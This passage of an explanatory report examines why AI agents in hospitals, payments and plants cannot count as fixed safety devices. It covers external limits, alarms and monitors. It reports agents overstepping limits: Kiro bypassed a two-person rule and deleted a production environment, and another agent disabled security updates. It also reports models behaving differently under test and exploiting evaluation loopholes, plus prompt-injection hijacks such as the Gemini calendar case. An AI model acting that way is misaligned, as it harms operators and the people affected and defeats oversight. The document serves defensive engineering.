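Most agents coped well when Rabanser and colleagues renamed data fields, changed date formats and made tools fail at random a fifth of the time. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning harmed performance more, especially for several models on GAIA's open-ended tasks. The tests covered only a small part of what can change in a real computer system. Still, an organisation that reviews every database change but not its prompt edits may well be overlooking the greater risk.

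An agent's permissions affect how much damage a mistake can do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 reported incidents and found that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how much it is allowed to do between human checks. In one case from 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Incident reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they leave out the tasks that agents complete properly.

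### Changes in what the agent reads

A model's output depends on its context, which is all the text the harness sends with a request. This includes the instructions, the conversation so far, records the agent has looked up and notes it saved from earlier tasks. Two copies of the hospital agent that run identical software but have different saved notes may therefore treat the same patient differently.

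The context also has a maximum size. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) reports three long simulations, each with five agents. Two ran for the planned 52 weeks of simulated time, but the third stopped when the text for week 51 reached the limit. To avoid stopping, many harnesses shorten the context by summarising or deleting older material. The agent then continues without that material, which is harder to notice than a stop.

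An agent's behaviour can change after deployment if the software that runs it deletes its earlier reasoning, as happened with a bug in Claude Code. From 26 March 2026, the program was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead it cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic explains that Claude kept working with less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. In a hospital, an agent might halve a dose on Monday because the patient's kidneys are failing. If the software has deleted that reasoning by Wednesday, the agent may take the low dose for a mistake and raise it again.

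An agent's inputs change after deployment even when the harness keeps everything. Staff phrase requests in new ways, suppliers redesign their invoices, and patients arrive with combinations of illnesses that nobody tested. Agents are not good at recognising which of these they will fail on. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after every task, how confident it was in its result. Recent models had become better at matching their confidence to their overall success rate, but on the GAIA benchmark they were hardly any better at telling their successes from their failures. A treasury agent with this weakness might report 95% confidence across a month's invoices and get 95% of them right, but be unable to identify the ones it got wrong.

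Some input is hostile. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that the agent will read, such as an email. ASD's ACSC and its partners also describe an insider who asks a software-update agent to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. An average failure rate is a poor measure of this kind of risk, because someone who finds a wording that works on the treasury agent will use it again, perhaps on every payment, until somebody notices.

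Input from other agents can also change an agent's behaviour. The same agencies describe a group of agents that keep replanning and passing vague tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some then produce false information, which others accept as true. A less obvious change can occur with just two agents. If one reads invoices and passes the details to the treasury agent, an update to the invoice reader changes what the treasury agent receives. This can alter the treasury agent's behaviour even if the operator makes no changes to the treasury agent itself.

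### Different conduct under test

Realistic testing could in principle reveal all of these problems, unless the model behaves differently because it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. It warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment.

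ASD's ACSC and its partners attribute some of this change in behaviour to developers optimising agents to do well on important tests. This can affect an agent even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. Test patients often have tidy records, round-number weights and no relatives phoning the ward. If training rewarded careful answers to text like this, the agent may be more careful with test patients than with real ones.

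Running more trials doesn't solve this, because they only measure more precisely how the agent behaves under test. The hospital could instead replay real patient records and have the test harness hold back the final order. That removes many of the clues that the agent is being tested, though it may still notice that the pharmacy never responds.

### Few studies follow the same agent over time

Researchers have only recently begun to study systematically whether supposedly fixed models stay stable, according to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026). Repeated measurements of whole agents are even rarer. In one short example from *Agents of Discovery* (2025), a research agent built on GPT-4.1 repeated its work over five days, including a weekend. Its average results were fairly stable, but five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday.

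*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) uses a much larger data set, ranking 7,646 agents each week by the novelty of what they produce. An agent's rank in one week had a correlation of about 0.7 with its rank in the next, so one week's rank accounts for about half of the variation in the next (0.7² = 0.49). However, the ranks measure novelty, which is not useful in a treasury agent, rather than correctness.

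No published study appears to have tracked the error rate of an agent with write access to a clinical, industrial or payment system over a period of months. Operators therefore have little evidence that the rate stays constant.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a mistake on one step makes a mistake on the next no more or less likely. The chance that it completes k steps without error is

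0.99ᵏ

For 100 steps this is about 37%. If the treasury agent pays its four hundred suppliers with the same accuracy per payment, it pays them all correctly less than 2% of the time and makes four wrong payments on average. To complete 95% of 100-step tasks without error, an agent could make only about one mistake in 1,950 steps.

The 37% figure assumes that an agent's errors are independent, which they rarely are in practice. In the extreme case where an agent got every step wrong in 1% of tasks and made no errors in the rest, it would complete 99% of tasks with the same 99% accuracy per step. Agents also correct some of their own errors, so the 37% figure is not a forecast for any particular agent.

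Staff who check an agent's payments may miss errors that are concentrated in a few batches. When errors are scattered, nearly every batch contains some, so staff know they have to check. An agent whose errors cluster may produce months of perfect batches, and staff may have stopped checking by the time it gets a whole batch wrong.

### What 1,500 clean trials can show

In the vessel example, the cut-out could fail on no more than 0.002 of demands. Suppose the hospital wants the same figure for seriously wrong orders. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

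(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Setting 3/n equal to 0.002 gives n = 1,500. If one trial fails, the hospital needs about 2,400 trials to support the same claim.

Even a good agent will often fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.001, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 trials without a failure. The test is also slow because a qualified person has to judge every order. A pharmacist who checks 30 orders a day would need 50 working days.

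Strictly speaking, any change that could alter the agent's output on some input voids this evidence. Moving the agent's logs to another disk should not affect it. Some changes are harder to classify. If the bank lowers the treasury agent's payment ceiling, the agent can do less damage with a single payment, but it will also start receiving refusals that did not occur in testing. It might respond by splitting a large payment into several small ones. Anthropic made three consequential changes to Claude Code in just over six weeks in 2026, and at that pace the pharmacist would never finish gathering new evidence.

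After an update, the hospital would need to rerun far more than 1,500 old cases as a regression test to carry its earlier evidence forward. If it reran 500 and every order came out the same, the update could still have changed the outcome in up to 0.6% of cases by the 3/n rule, three times the allowance of 0.2%. With 1,500 unchanged cases, that figure falls to 0.2%. In the worst case, all of those changes are new failures, and adding them to the original 0.2% gives a limit of roughly 0.4%.

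Correlated errors weaken the evidence further. Imagine that the 1,500 trials are really 300 patient cases, each reworded five ways. If the agent misunderstands one wording of a case, it will probably misunderstand the others. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,500 trials are worth about 500, and the bound rises from 0.002 to 0.006. If ρ is 1, they are worth 300 and the bound is 0.01.

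Trials on different patients can still be affected by the same conditions. If testers run all 1,500 trials on one quiet Sunday, they learn only how the agent performs under those conditions, and a fault like Anthropic's misrouting could begin the next day. Spreading the trials over different hours and days reduces this problem, but it can't make up for kinds of case that the testers left out.

### Could a pinned agent count as a fixed device?

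A developer might reply that operators can avoid most of this variation. They can pin the model by asking the provider for one dated version instead of the latest. They can also freeze the prompts and tools, clear the agent's memory after each task and run regression tests before every change. On this view, a pinned agent is conventional software with unusually complicated input, so ordinary engineering controls should be enough.

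Some evidence suggests that a deployed model can remain stable. Tschisgale and Wulff found no trend over three months in a pinned version of GPT-4o. Chauvin and colleagues saw no suspected change on 160 of their 189 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 suspected changes involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and serve. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name.

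The same work still found differences between June and August under a pinned Claude name, and Claude began refusing two veterinary questions. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a clearer case, using the same dated version of GPT-4o as Tschisgale and Wulff. An effect appeared in all eight runs of an experiment in May 2026 but in none of the eight runs in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. That is possible, but different serving software could produce the same result, and one case can't show how common such changes are.

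*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gives a weaker example. A database function generated by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, possibly only because of random sampling. A customer usually can't tell random sampling from a change to the model, so they largely have to trust that a pinned model name still refers to the same model.

An operator that doesn't want to rely on the promise can run an open-weight model on its own servers and use Thinking Machines' method to fix the order of addition. The table compares the two arrangements when the operator also freezes the prompts, tools and permissions in both.

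| Source of variation | Pinned model at a provider | Frozen model on the operator's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | None until the provider retires the old one | None until the operator chooses one |
| Serving faults | Remain | Remain, but the operator can investigate them |
| Random sampling | Stops at temperature zero, where available | Stops at temperature zero |
| Rounding differences | Remain | Stop, at some cost in speed |
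| Saved memory | Stops if the harness clears it | Stops if the harness clears it |
| Shortened context in long tasks | Remains | Remains |
| New or hostile input | Remains | Remains |
| Updates to other agents | Remain | Remain |
| Different conduct under test | Remains | Remains |

Running the model in-house improves safety because engineers can then reproduce a dosing error and check that their correction works, as they would with an infusion pump.

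Even if an agent always gives the same answer to one input, that doesn't show what it will do with a slightly different one. If a cut-out trips at 280°C in a test, engineers can be confident that it will also trip at 290°C, but they can't generalise from an agent's test results in this way. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a travel-booking agent that books the right flight for "Friday morning" and the wrong one for "Friday AM". A hospital will almost never send an agent the same input twice, so nearly every real case will differ from the cases tested.

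Freezing an agent also has drawbacks. Its medical knowledge goes out of date, and any weakness that attackers discover stays in place. Providers eventually retire old versions, and then the operator has to switch whether or not it has finished testing the replacement. A predetermined change control plan can set the procedure for that switch, but the operator still needs to run the 1,500 trials.

Pinning is still worth requiring, since it keeps test results valid for longer and makes faults easier to trace. But it doesn't justify assigning the agent a probability of failure on demand and counting the agent as a protective layer.

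## Limits enforced outside the agent

Because an agent can't count as a protective layer, the first layer has to be a limit that the agent can't exceed or edit. If a bank refuses any payment above $20,000, it will refuse one of $90,000 whether the agent misread an invoice, followed an attacker's instructions or ran on a faulty server. The company can rely on this limit without knowing the agent's error rate, but it needs to choose the right figure and make sure that no payment can avoid the check.

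### One request, step by step

Suppose the treasury agent proposes to pay a supplier $18,000. The harness passes the request to a checker, a separate program that contains no language model. The checker first looks up whether the agent may make payments at all, then compares the details with fixed rules: the payee must be on the approved list, the account number must match the one on file, and the amount must be below the ceiling. If the request passes, the checker sends it to the bank. If it breaks a rule, the checker refuses it and gives the model the reason. Some requests, such as the first payment to a new account, go to a member of staff.

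*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence for robots that AI agents direct. Its checker can also modify a request, for example by making a robot arm grasp an object with less force because people are nearby. Modifying requests suits payments and prescriptions less well. Cutting a $30,000 payment to $20,000 leaves an invoice part-paid, and a reduced dose of an antibiotic may not cure the infection, so it is usually safer to refuse the request or ask a person.

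The agent must also be unable to change the data that the rules rely on. Many drugs have a maximum dose per kilogram of body weight. If the hospital agent can edit a patient's recorded weight, changing 50 kg to 80 kg raises the permitted dose by 60% without changing the rule. A treasury agent that may pay only approved suppliers can pay anyone if it can add suppliers to the approved list.

ASD's ACSC and its partners warn against checking permissions only when a system starts up, because an attacker may later exploit an outdated "allow" decision. The checker should assess every request afresh, which need not take long. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, the checks before an action took less than a microsecond in 99% of cases, although they expect messages between programs on a real robot to add 100 to 500 microseconds per call. That delay is too long for some motor controls, though it would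 not matter for a payment.

Designers also have to decide what happens if the checker crashes. Qin and colleagues' design then blocks all actions, which they concede could itself cause failures when time is short.

### Dose limits, interlocks and trading controls

Many fixed devices already have limits like these. A hospital infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a programmed rate, often has a drug library with soft and hard limits. Suppose a hospital sets a soft limit of 10 units an hour and a hard limit of 20 for one drug. A nurse who enters 12 gets a warning but can confirm the dose, because some patients need it. If the nurse types 120 by mistake, the pump rejects it.

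A soft limit makes a nurse stop and think before confirming a dose. It loses most of its value if the hospital agent programs the pump, because the agent can send the confirmation as easily as it sent the dose. The hospital should treat soft limits as hard ones for the agent, or require a person to confirm. Even a hard limit applies only to the drug selected on the pump, and many pumps also let users run an infusion outside the drug library.

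An interlock blocks an action until some condition holds. A microwave oven won't run with its door open, and a factory heater may be unable to start until a sensor detects water flowing through it. If the plant agent sends the start command before then, the heater stays off. Safety instrumented systems, such as the cut-out on the heated vessel, act without waiting for a command.

Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires US stockbrokers to have pre-trade limits, which stop a bad order before it reaches the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) summarises the rule. A broker's controls must block duplicate orders, orders of an abnormal price or size, and orders that would take a customer, or the whole firm, past a preset credit or capital threshold. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive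 must certify annually that they comply.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. The old function no longer stopped when an order was complete, because in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested the function.

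On 1 August, customers' orders activated the old function on the eighth server. Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small orders into millions, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those as well.

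Knight did have some limits. It checked orders before they reached the router and capped their price, although the cap didn't apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order, and the firm's unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it showed trades only after they had happened and didn't display the limits.

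The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it, and none that automatically blocked new orders once the whole firm reached a capital threshold. In October 2011, Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million by mistakenly using test data in live trading. It fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

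The router was the last step before the market, so Knight's earlier checks could not catch an error that began in the router. Similarly, checking the invoices that go into the treasury agent will not catch a mistake the agent makes afterwards, so the final check has to come between the agent and the bank.

### Permissions that fit the task

An agent should have only the access its task requires, a principle security engineers call least privilege. ASD's ACSC and its partners give two examples of excessive access: a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings instead of only its user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

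Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes suitable permissions for an agent at a water treatment plant: it may keep the reservoir between two levels, may never exceed a set pressure, and must refer anything else to a person. If the agent instead inherits a general "manage water systems" permission from whoever installed it, an attacker who takes it over could raise chlorine to toxic levels. Kolhe's example of a narrower credential names the agent and the person it acts for, and lets the agent write to one piece of equipment. Kolhe leads a product team at Okta, which sells access controls, so he or she has a commercial interest in the argument, but limiting the credential reduces the possible damage regardless of who sells the software.

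Reading and writing should have separate credentials. The hospital agent may need to read records from the whole hospital but write orders for only one ward. Kolhe cites a demonstration from August 2025 in which researchers used a malicious calendar invitation to hijack Google's Gemini and operate lights, shutters and boilers. Permission to read a calendar should not have included control of a boiler. Separate credentials help most when the harness withholds the write credential while the agent reads material from strangers, because an attacker can still trick an agent that holds both at once.

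Even if an agent's credential is narrow, a person without that access can get the agent to act for them. This is called the "confused deputy" problem. For example, a clerk who can't release payments might ask the treasury agent to do it. The checker should therefore look up the permissions of both the agent and the person making the request.

### The largest loss that two caps allow

Suppose the bank limits the treasury agent to $20,000 per payment and $100,000 per hour. With only the per-payment cap, the agent could wrongly send $20,000 to each of its four hundred suppliers and lose $8 million in one batch. With only the hourly cap, it could lose $100,000 in a single wrong payment. With both, it can make at most five $20,000 payments in an hour.

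The total loss depends on how long the fault continues. If staff stop the agent after T hours, the most it can have paid out is

L = H × ⌈T⌉

where H is the hourly cap and ⌈T⌉ is T rounded up to a whole number. A fault lasting half an hour can cost $100,000, and one lasting three and a half hours can cost $400,000. If it starts at six on Friday evening and nobody notices until nine on Monday morning, it lasts 63 hours and can cost $6.3 million.

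The formula assumes that each time the bank receives a payment, it adds up the payments from the previous 60 minutes. If the total resets on the hour instead, the agent could pay out $100,000 at 10:59 and another $100,000 at 11:01.

A further cap of $250,000 in any 24 hours would reduce the worst case for that weekend to $750,000. If the company instead gave the agent a $250,000 allowance that only a person could renew, the agent could lose no more than that, however long the fault went unnoticed.

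Caps also delay legitimate payments. If the agent has to pay 400 suppliers an average of $1,500 each, the $600,000 total takes at least five hours to pay under the hourly cap and two days under the 24-hour cap. Staff could raise the caps for that batch, as long as the agent's credential can't be used to raise them.

The bank has to count payments from every copy of the agent together. If five copies each have their own $100,000 hourly cap, the company's limit is really $500,000 an hour. The bank should also count each payment when it accepts the payment, before settlement. Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders, so they understated how much the firm could lose.

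Rate limits do the same for actions without a price. A hospital could limit its agent to cancelling ten medication orders an hour. That would prevent a fault from clearing a whole ward's prescriptions in a minute, although one of the ten orders could still be for a drug that a patient can't do without.

### A simple controller that takes over

Refusing the plant agent's requests isn't enough, because a vessel may keep heating after the agent's last permitted command. Engineers handle this with runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the process and transfers control when the process gets too close to danger. A well-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Qin and colleagues describe as a high-assurance controller that can override one that performs better but is less thoroughly verified.

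In the factory, the agent would choose temperatures as long as the vessel stayed well inside its safe range. A separate monitor would read the sensor directly. If the temperature reached a boundary, the monitor would disconnect the agent and hand control to a simpler controller that only turns off the heat and opens the cooling water. Engineers can test this controller thoroughly because it has only those two actions.

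The boundary must leave the simple controller enough time to work:

boundary = limit − (r × t) − s

Here r is the fastest rate at which the temperature can rise, t is the time needed to detect the problem and switch controllers, and s is the further rise from heat already stored in the equipment. For example, suppose a vessel must stay below 200°C. It can heat up by 3°C a minute, detection and switching take two minutes, and stored heat adds another 5°C. The boundary is 200 − (3 × 2) − 5, or 189°C.

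If the agent can also close the cooling valve, the temperature might rise by 8°C a minute, and the boundary falls to 179°C. The calculation depends on everything the agent's credential allows, so an agent with fewer permissions can safely run the vessel closer to its limit. The agent's error rate isn't part of the calculation.

Hospitals have no equally simple controller for prescribing. Suspending every order would stop the agent's mistakes, but it would also stop the patients' treatment.

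### Official guidance for industrial plants

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* advises plant operators on where to place AI. The voluntary guidance was published in December 2025 with the backing of eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means equipment and software that control physical processes, such as those at a dam or a water treatment works.

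The firmest advice from CISA and its partners is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The agencies place language models mainly on a company's business networks, where the models may work on data exported from the plant. They prefer designs that push data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network. The agencies also want operators to set performance thresholds below which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control.

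The plant agent doesn't fit this pattern, because its credential lets it change settings directly. Under the agencies' preferred design, it would receive copies of the readings and recommend settings, and staff would review its recommendations through the plant's usual procedure for changes. An agent's error would then reach the heaters only if a person also made a mistake, but the company would lose much of the speed it wanted from an agent.

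The agencies don't rule out direct control, but they advise limiting it when no person is involved because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI updates control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person must step in. They also suggest that experienced operators can move from fixed thresholds towards software that detects unusual behaviour. Such software might catch subtler faults, but it can also make errors, so adding it to fixed limits is safer than replacing them with it.

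### Testing a checker in simulation

Qin and colleagues tested their checker on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. In about half of 1,000 trials, the agent attempted something unauthorised, such as entering a forbidden zone. The checker blocked 490 of 507 such attempts and no legitimate actions. A simpler set of static rules stopped about 60% of the attempts, because it missed violations that depended on context.

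They also tested an approval gate for riskier actions in a space shared with people. The system blocked every unapproved request with the gate in place and none without it. But the approvals were simulated by software that granted them at random. The result confirms that the gate works as designed, but the experiment didn't test whether people would approve the right requests.

Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass their checker, provided the robot accepts commands from nowhere else. This property, called complete mediation, doesn't guarantee that the checker decides correctly. The checker examined and allowed all 17 unauthorised actions that got through, mainly because the rules didn't properly cover actions that were allowed in one setting but not in another.

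The rate of 17 in 507 attempts, about 0.034, can't be used as a probability of failure on demand, because the researchers chose the mix of violations and ran everything in a simulator. If it could, it would fall in the SIL 1 band. The absence of wrongly blocked requests is also partly due to the set-up, which drew a clear line between permitted and forbidden actions. The researchers expect real rules to be less clear.

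Checks made only before an action missed every problem that arose after the action started, such as a person walking into the robot's path. Continuous monitoring detected 61% of these problems, but that figure depends largely on the sensitivity settings the researchers chose.

### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

Amazon and the press disagree about the cause of an outage involving Kiro, a coding agent that had too much access. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes in December 2025, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the newspaper's unnamed sources, who said that engineers had let the agent work without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

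Amazon blames user error, a misconfigured role that gave the wrong access, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. It calls the interruption brief, although the Financial Times put it at 13 hours. Amazon also says the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The company denies the newspaper's claim of a second outage, a dispute that TechTarget dates to February 2026. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error but points out that an agent made it in this case.

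Both explanations can be true, since the agent may have chosen the deletion and the role may have allowed it. Either way, a credential without permission to delete that environment would have prevented the outage. Amazon's explanation is a good argument for external limits because it attributes the failure to the access controls.

It is also unclear from the accounts whether a limit already existed. Amazon lists mandatory peer review among the safeguards it added afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the two-person rule that Wang and colleagues say Kiro bypassed. Perhaps the earlier rule didn't cover the role Kiro used. Amazon's internal report might settle this, but the company has not published it.

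### Harm within the limits

An agent can cause harm without exceeding any limit. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent whose goal is to keep a system running and which disables security updates to avoid restarts. It may have permission to change the update settings, and the system does stay up. The treasury agent could pay a genuine supplier $19,500 for goods that never arrived, and both caps would allow it.

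Some harm comes from combinations of permitted actions. Two drugs may each be within their dose limits but dangerous together. A hospital with 1,000 drugs has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three, so nobody can write a tested rule for every combination. In a factory, settings of 150°C and 180°C might both be safe even though switching between them every few minutes gradually cracks the metal. A checker that keeps a history could block the tenth switch in an hour, but only if an engineer has anticipated that danger.

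Tighter limits would catch more errors but also block more legitimate work. A checker could recognise every wrong dose only if it could determine the right one, and a hospital with such a checker would have little need for the agent.

Limits also don't prevent omissions. If the hospital agent never orders a patient's blood thinner, the checker receives no request to refuse, so someone has to notice that the drug is missing.

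## Alarms that tell people an agent is going wrong

When an agent causes harm that no checker can block, people need a way to find out about it. For fixed devices, that is usually an alarm. Hospitals, factories and stock markets have each had to work out when an alarm helps and when it only distracts people.

### Rules for medical, industrial and trading alarms

IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, ranks alarms by how serious the harm will be if nobody responds and how soon it can begin. Harm is "immediate" if it can develop before a person would usually have time to correct the problem, "prompt" if there is usually enough time, and "delayed" if there is more time than that.

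| Harm if nobody responds | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High priority | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

A ventilator's maker can give the alarm for a loose tube high priority before sale, because a loose tube endangers every patient who depends on the machine. But when an agent cancels a drug order, the alarm's priority has to depend on the drug and the patient. Cancelling a vitamin tablet may not matter, cancelling a blood thinner can cause a fatal clot days later, and cancelling a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure can kill within minutes. The software that works out the priority can also make mistakes.

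Factories follow IEC 62682 or the closely related American standard ISA-18.2. Before adding an alarm under either standard, engineers write down its likely cause, what happens if the operator ignores it, the correct response and how long the operator has to respond. An alarm that reads "The agent has requested a setting above its limit three times in ten minutes, so switch to manual control within five minutes" would meet these requirements, while "The plant agent is behaving unusually" would be too vague.

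The same standards give benchmarks for how many alarms one operator can handle. An average of one every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day, is probably acceptable. Two every ten minutes, or roughly 300 a day, is about the most an operator can manage, and more than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. These figures are for people whose main job is to watch a process, so a pharmacist or an accountant with other work to do could presumably handle fewer.

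Article 16 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, often called RTS 6, requires investment firms to monitor their trading algorithms in real time and generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Both the trader in charge and a risk control function that doesn't report to that trader must monitor the algorithms. The firm must have a process for acting on alerts, including an orderly withdrawal from the market if necessary. It must also test its contact channels so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, even outside trading hours. A companion rule for trading venues, on EUR-Lex, states that alerts should be as close to instantaneous as technically possible if they are to be effective.

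A fast machine can still do a lot in five seconds. Knight Capital's faulty router averaged about 7,400 trades in every five seconds of its 45-minute failure. According to the SEC's order, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails about an error in the router before the market opened that morning. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

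People who hear too many unnecessary alarms begin to ignore them, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) reports on every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent, but staff still heard 187 per bed per day. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% false.

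An alarm can also be accurate and still require no action. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and found that 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no response. The more of these alarms nurses had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the more slowly they reacted to the next one. The study was observational, so alarm fatigue may not be the only reason, but the pattern is what one would expect if nurses learn that most alarms need no response.

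Some missed alarms are fatal. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of them resulted in death. Hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the true number is probably higher.

An agent's monitor could easily produce the same kind of accurate but useless alarm. The treasury agent will make an unusual number of payments at the end of the financial year, and a monitor that flags this will be right every time, but the accountant will already know about it.

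### What an agent's monitor should watch

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's reasoning, tool choices and exchanges with other software arrive faster than a person can meaningfully review them. A monitor therefore has to select what needs review, preferably from records that the harness and the bank's or hospital's computers keep, since the model doesn't write those. The records need to show which actions were the agent's. If a hospital agent logs in as a nurse, nobody can separate its orders from the nurse's. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends giving each agent its own identity, logging and monitoring its activity, and naming someone responsible for it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

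Refused requests are the easiest signal to collect, because the checker already has a list of them. A single refusal is often harmless, as when a genuine $21,000 invoice exceeds the $20,000 cap. Ten refusals in a minute, or several different attempts to make the same payment, should prompt someone to investigate.

A monitor needs to compare the number of actions an agent takes with the number in similar periods, such as the same weekday in earlier months. Too little activity matters as much as too much. If the hospital agent usually orders blood thinners for about 40 patients each morning and one day orders them for 25, a monitor can flag the drop. To catch a single forgotten patient, the hospital would need a separate program that lists everyone whose condition normally calls for the drug but who has no order for it.

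Agents rarely access a new system, so an alarm should sound every time one does. The treasury agent deals with a bank, an accounting program and perhaps an email server, so a connection to the personnel database would stand out.

Engineers use a heartbeat, a short message that the harness sends every few seconds, to detect a loss of contact. The alarm must sound when the message fails to arrive, because a crashed harness can't send a warning. For the plant agent, the permitted gap depends on the process safety time. If the vessel can overheat in ten minutes and an operator needs six to respond, checking for the heartbeat every five minutes is too slow.

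Configuration changes are also simple to detect. A program can compare the agent's current prompt, tools, permissions and model name with the versions the operator approved, and raise an alarm at any difference. It won't detect changes on the provider's servers. Detecting those requires repeated tests like the one Chauvin and colleagues designed.

Harmful sequences of permitted steps are much harder to detect. The treasury agent may have permission to update a supplier's bank details and to pay that supplier. If it updates the details because of an email from someone claiming to be the supplier, then immediately makes a payment, the company has probably paid a fraudster. A monitor that checks each step separately would not raise an alarm.

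### Predicting where a sequence will lead

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a monitor that tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules assign the 60 possible combinations to five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, an agent that has read a password is at "elevated". If it then sends something irreversibly over the network, such as an email, it moves to "violated" and stays there.

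The monitor treats the agent's progress as a Markov chain, a model in which the next level depends only on the current one. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the probabilities from 2,375 recorded steps. An agent at "mild" had a 74% chance of staying there on the next step, a 13% chance of moving to "elevated" and a 13% chance of going straight to "violated". From "elevated", the chance of a violation on the next step was 7%. The chance that an agent at "mild" commits a violation within two steps is therefore

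0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24

The three terms cover a violation on the first step, one on the second step after staying at "mild", and one on the second step after moving to "elevated". Over five steps, the probability of a violation rises to about 46%. The monitor uses separate probabilities for each type of task and intervenes when the risk passes a threshold. It can block the action, warn the agent, suggest a safer alternative or wait for a person's approval.

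For the test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet worked through 40 office and computing tasks in a simulated environment over 357 runs. The researchers set aside 72 of these runs, 38 of which contained a violation. The monitor caught 36 of the 38 (94.7%), an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 harmless runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the harmless runs. When it could also see the three most recent actions, it caught 57.9% but wrongly flagged 47.1%.

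The result is less impressive because the type of task largely predicted whether a run contained a violation. All 100 communication runs contained one, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, compared with only 6 of the other 157. A crude rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before it started would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 harmless runs (12%). That is about as good as the monitor's score, so the experiment doesn't show that following the sequence adds much to knowing the type of task.

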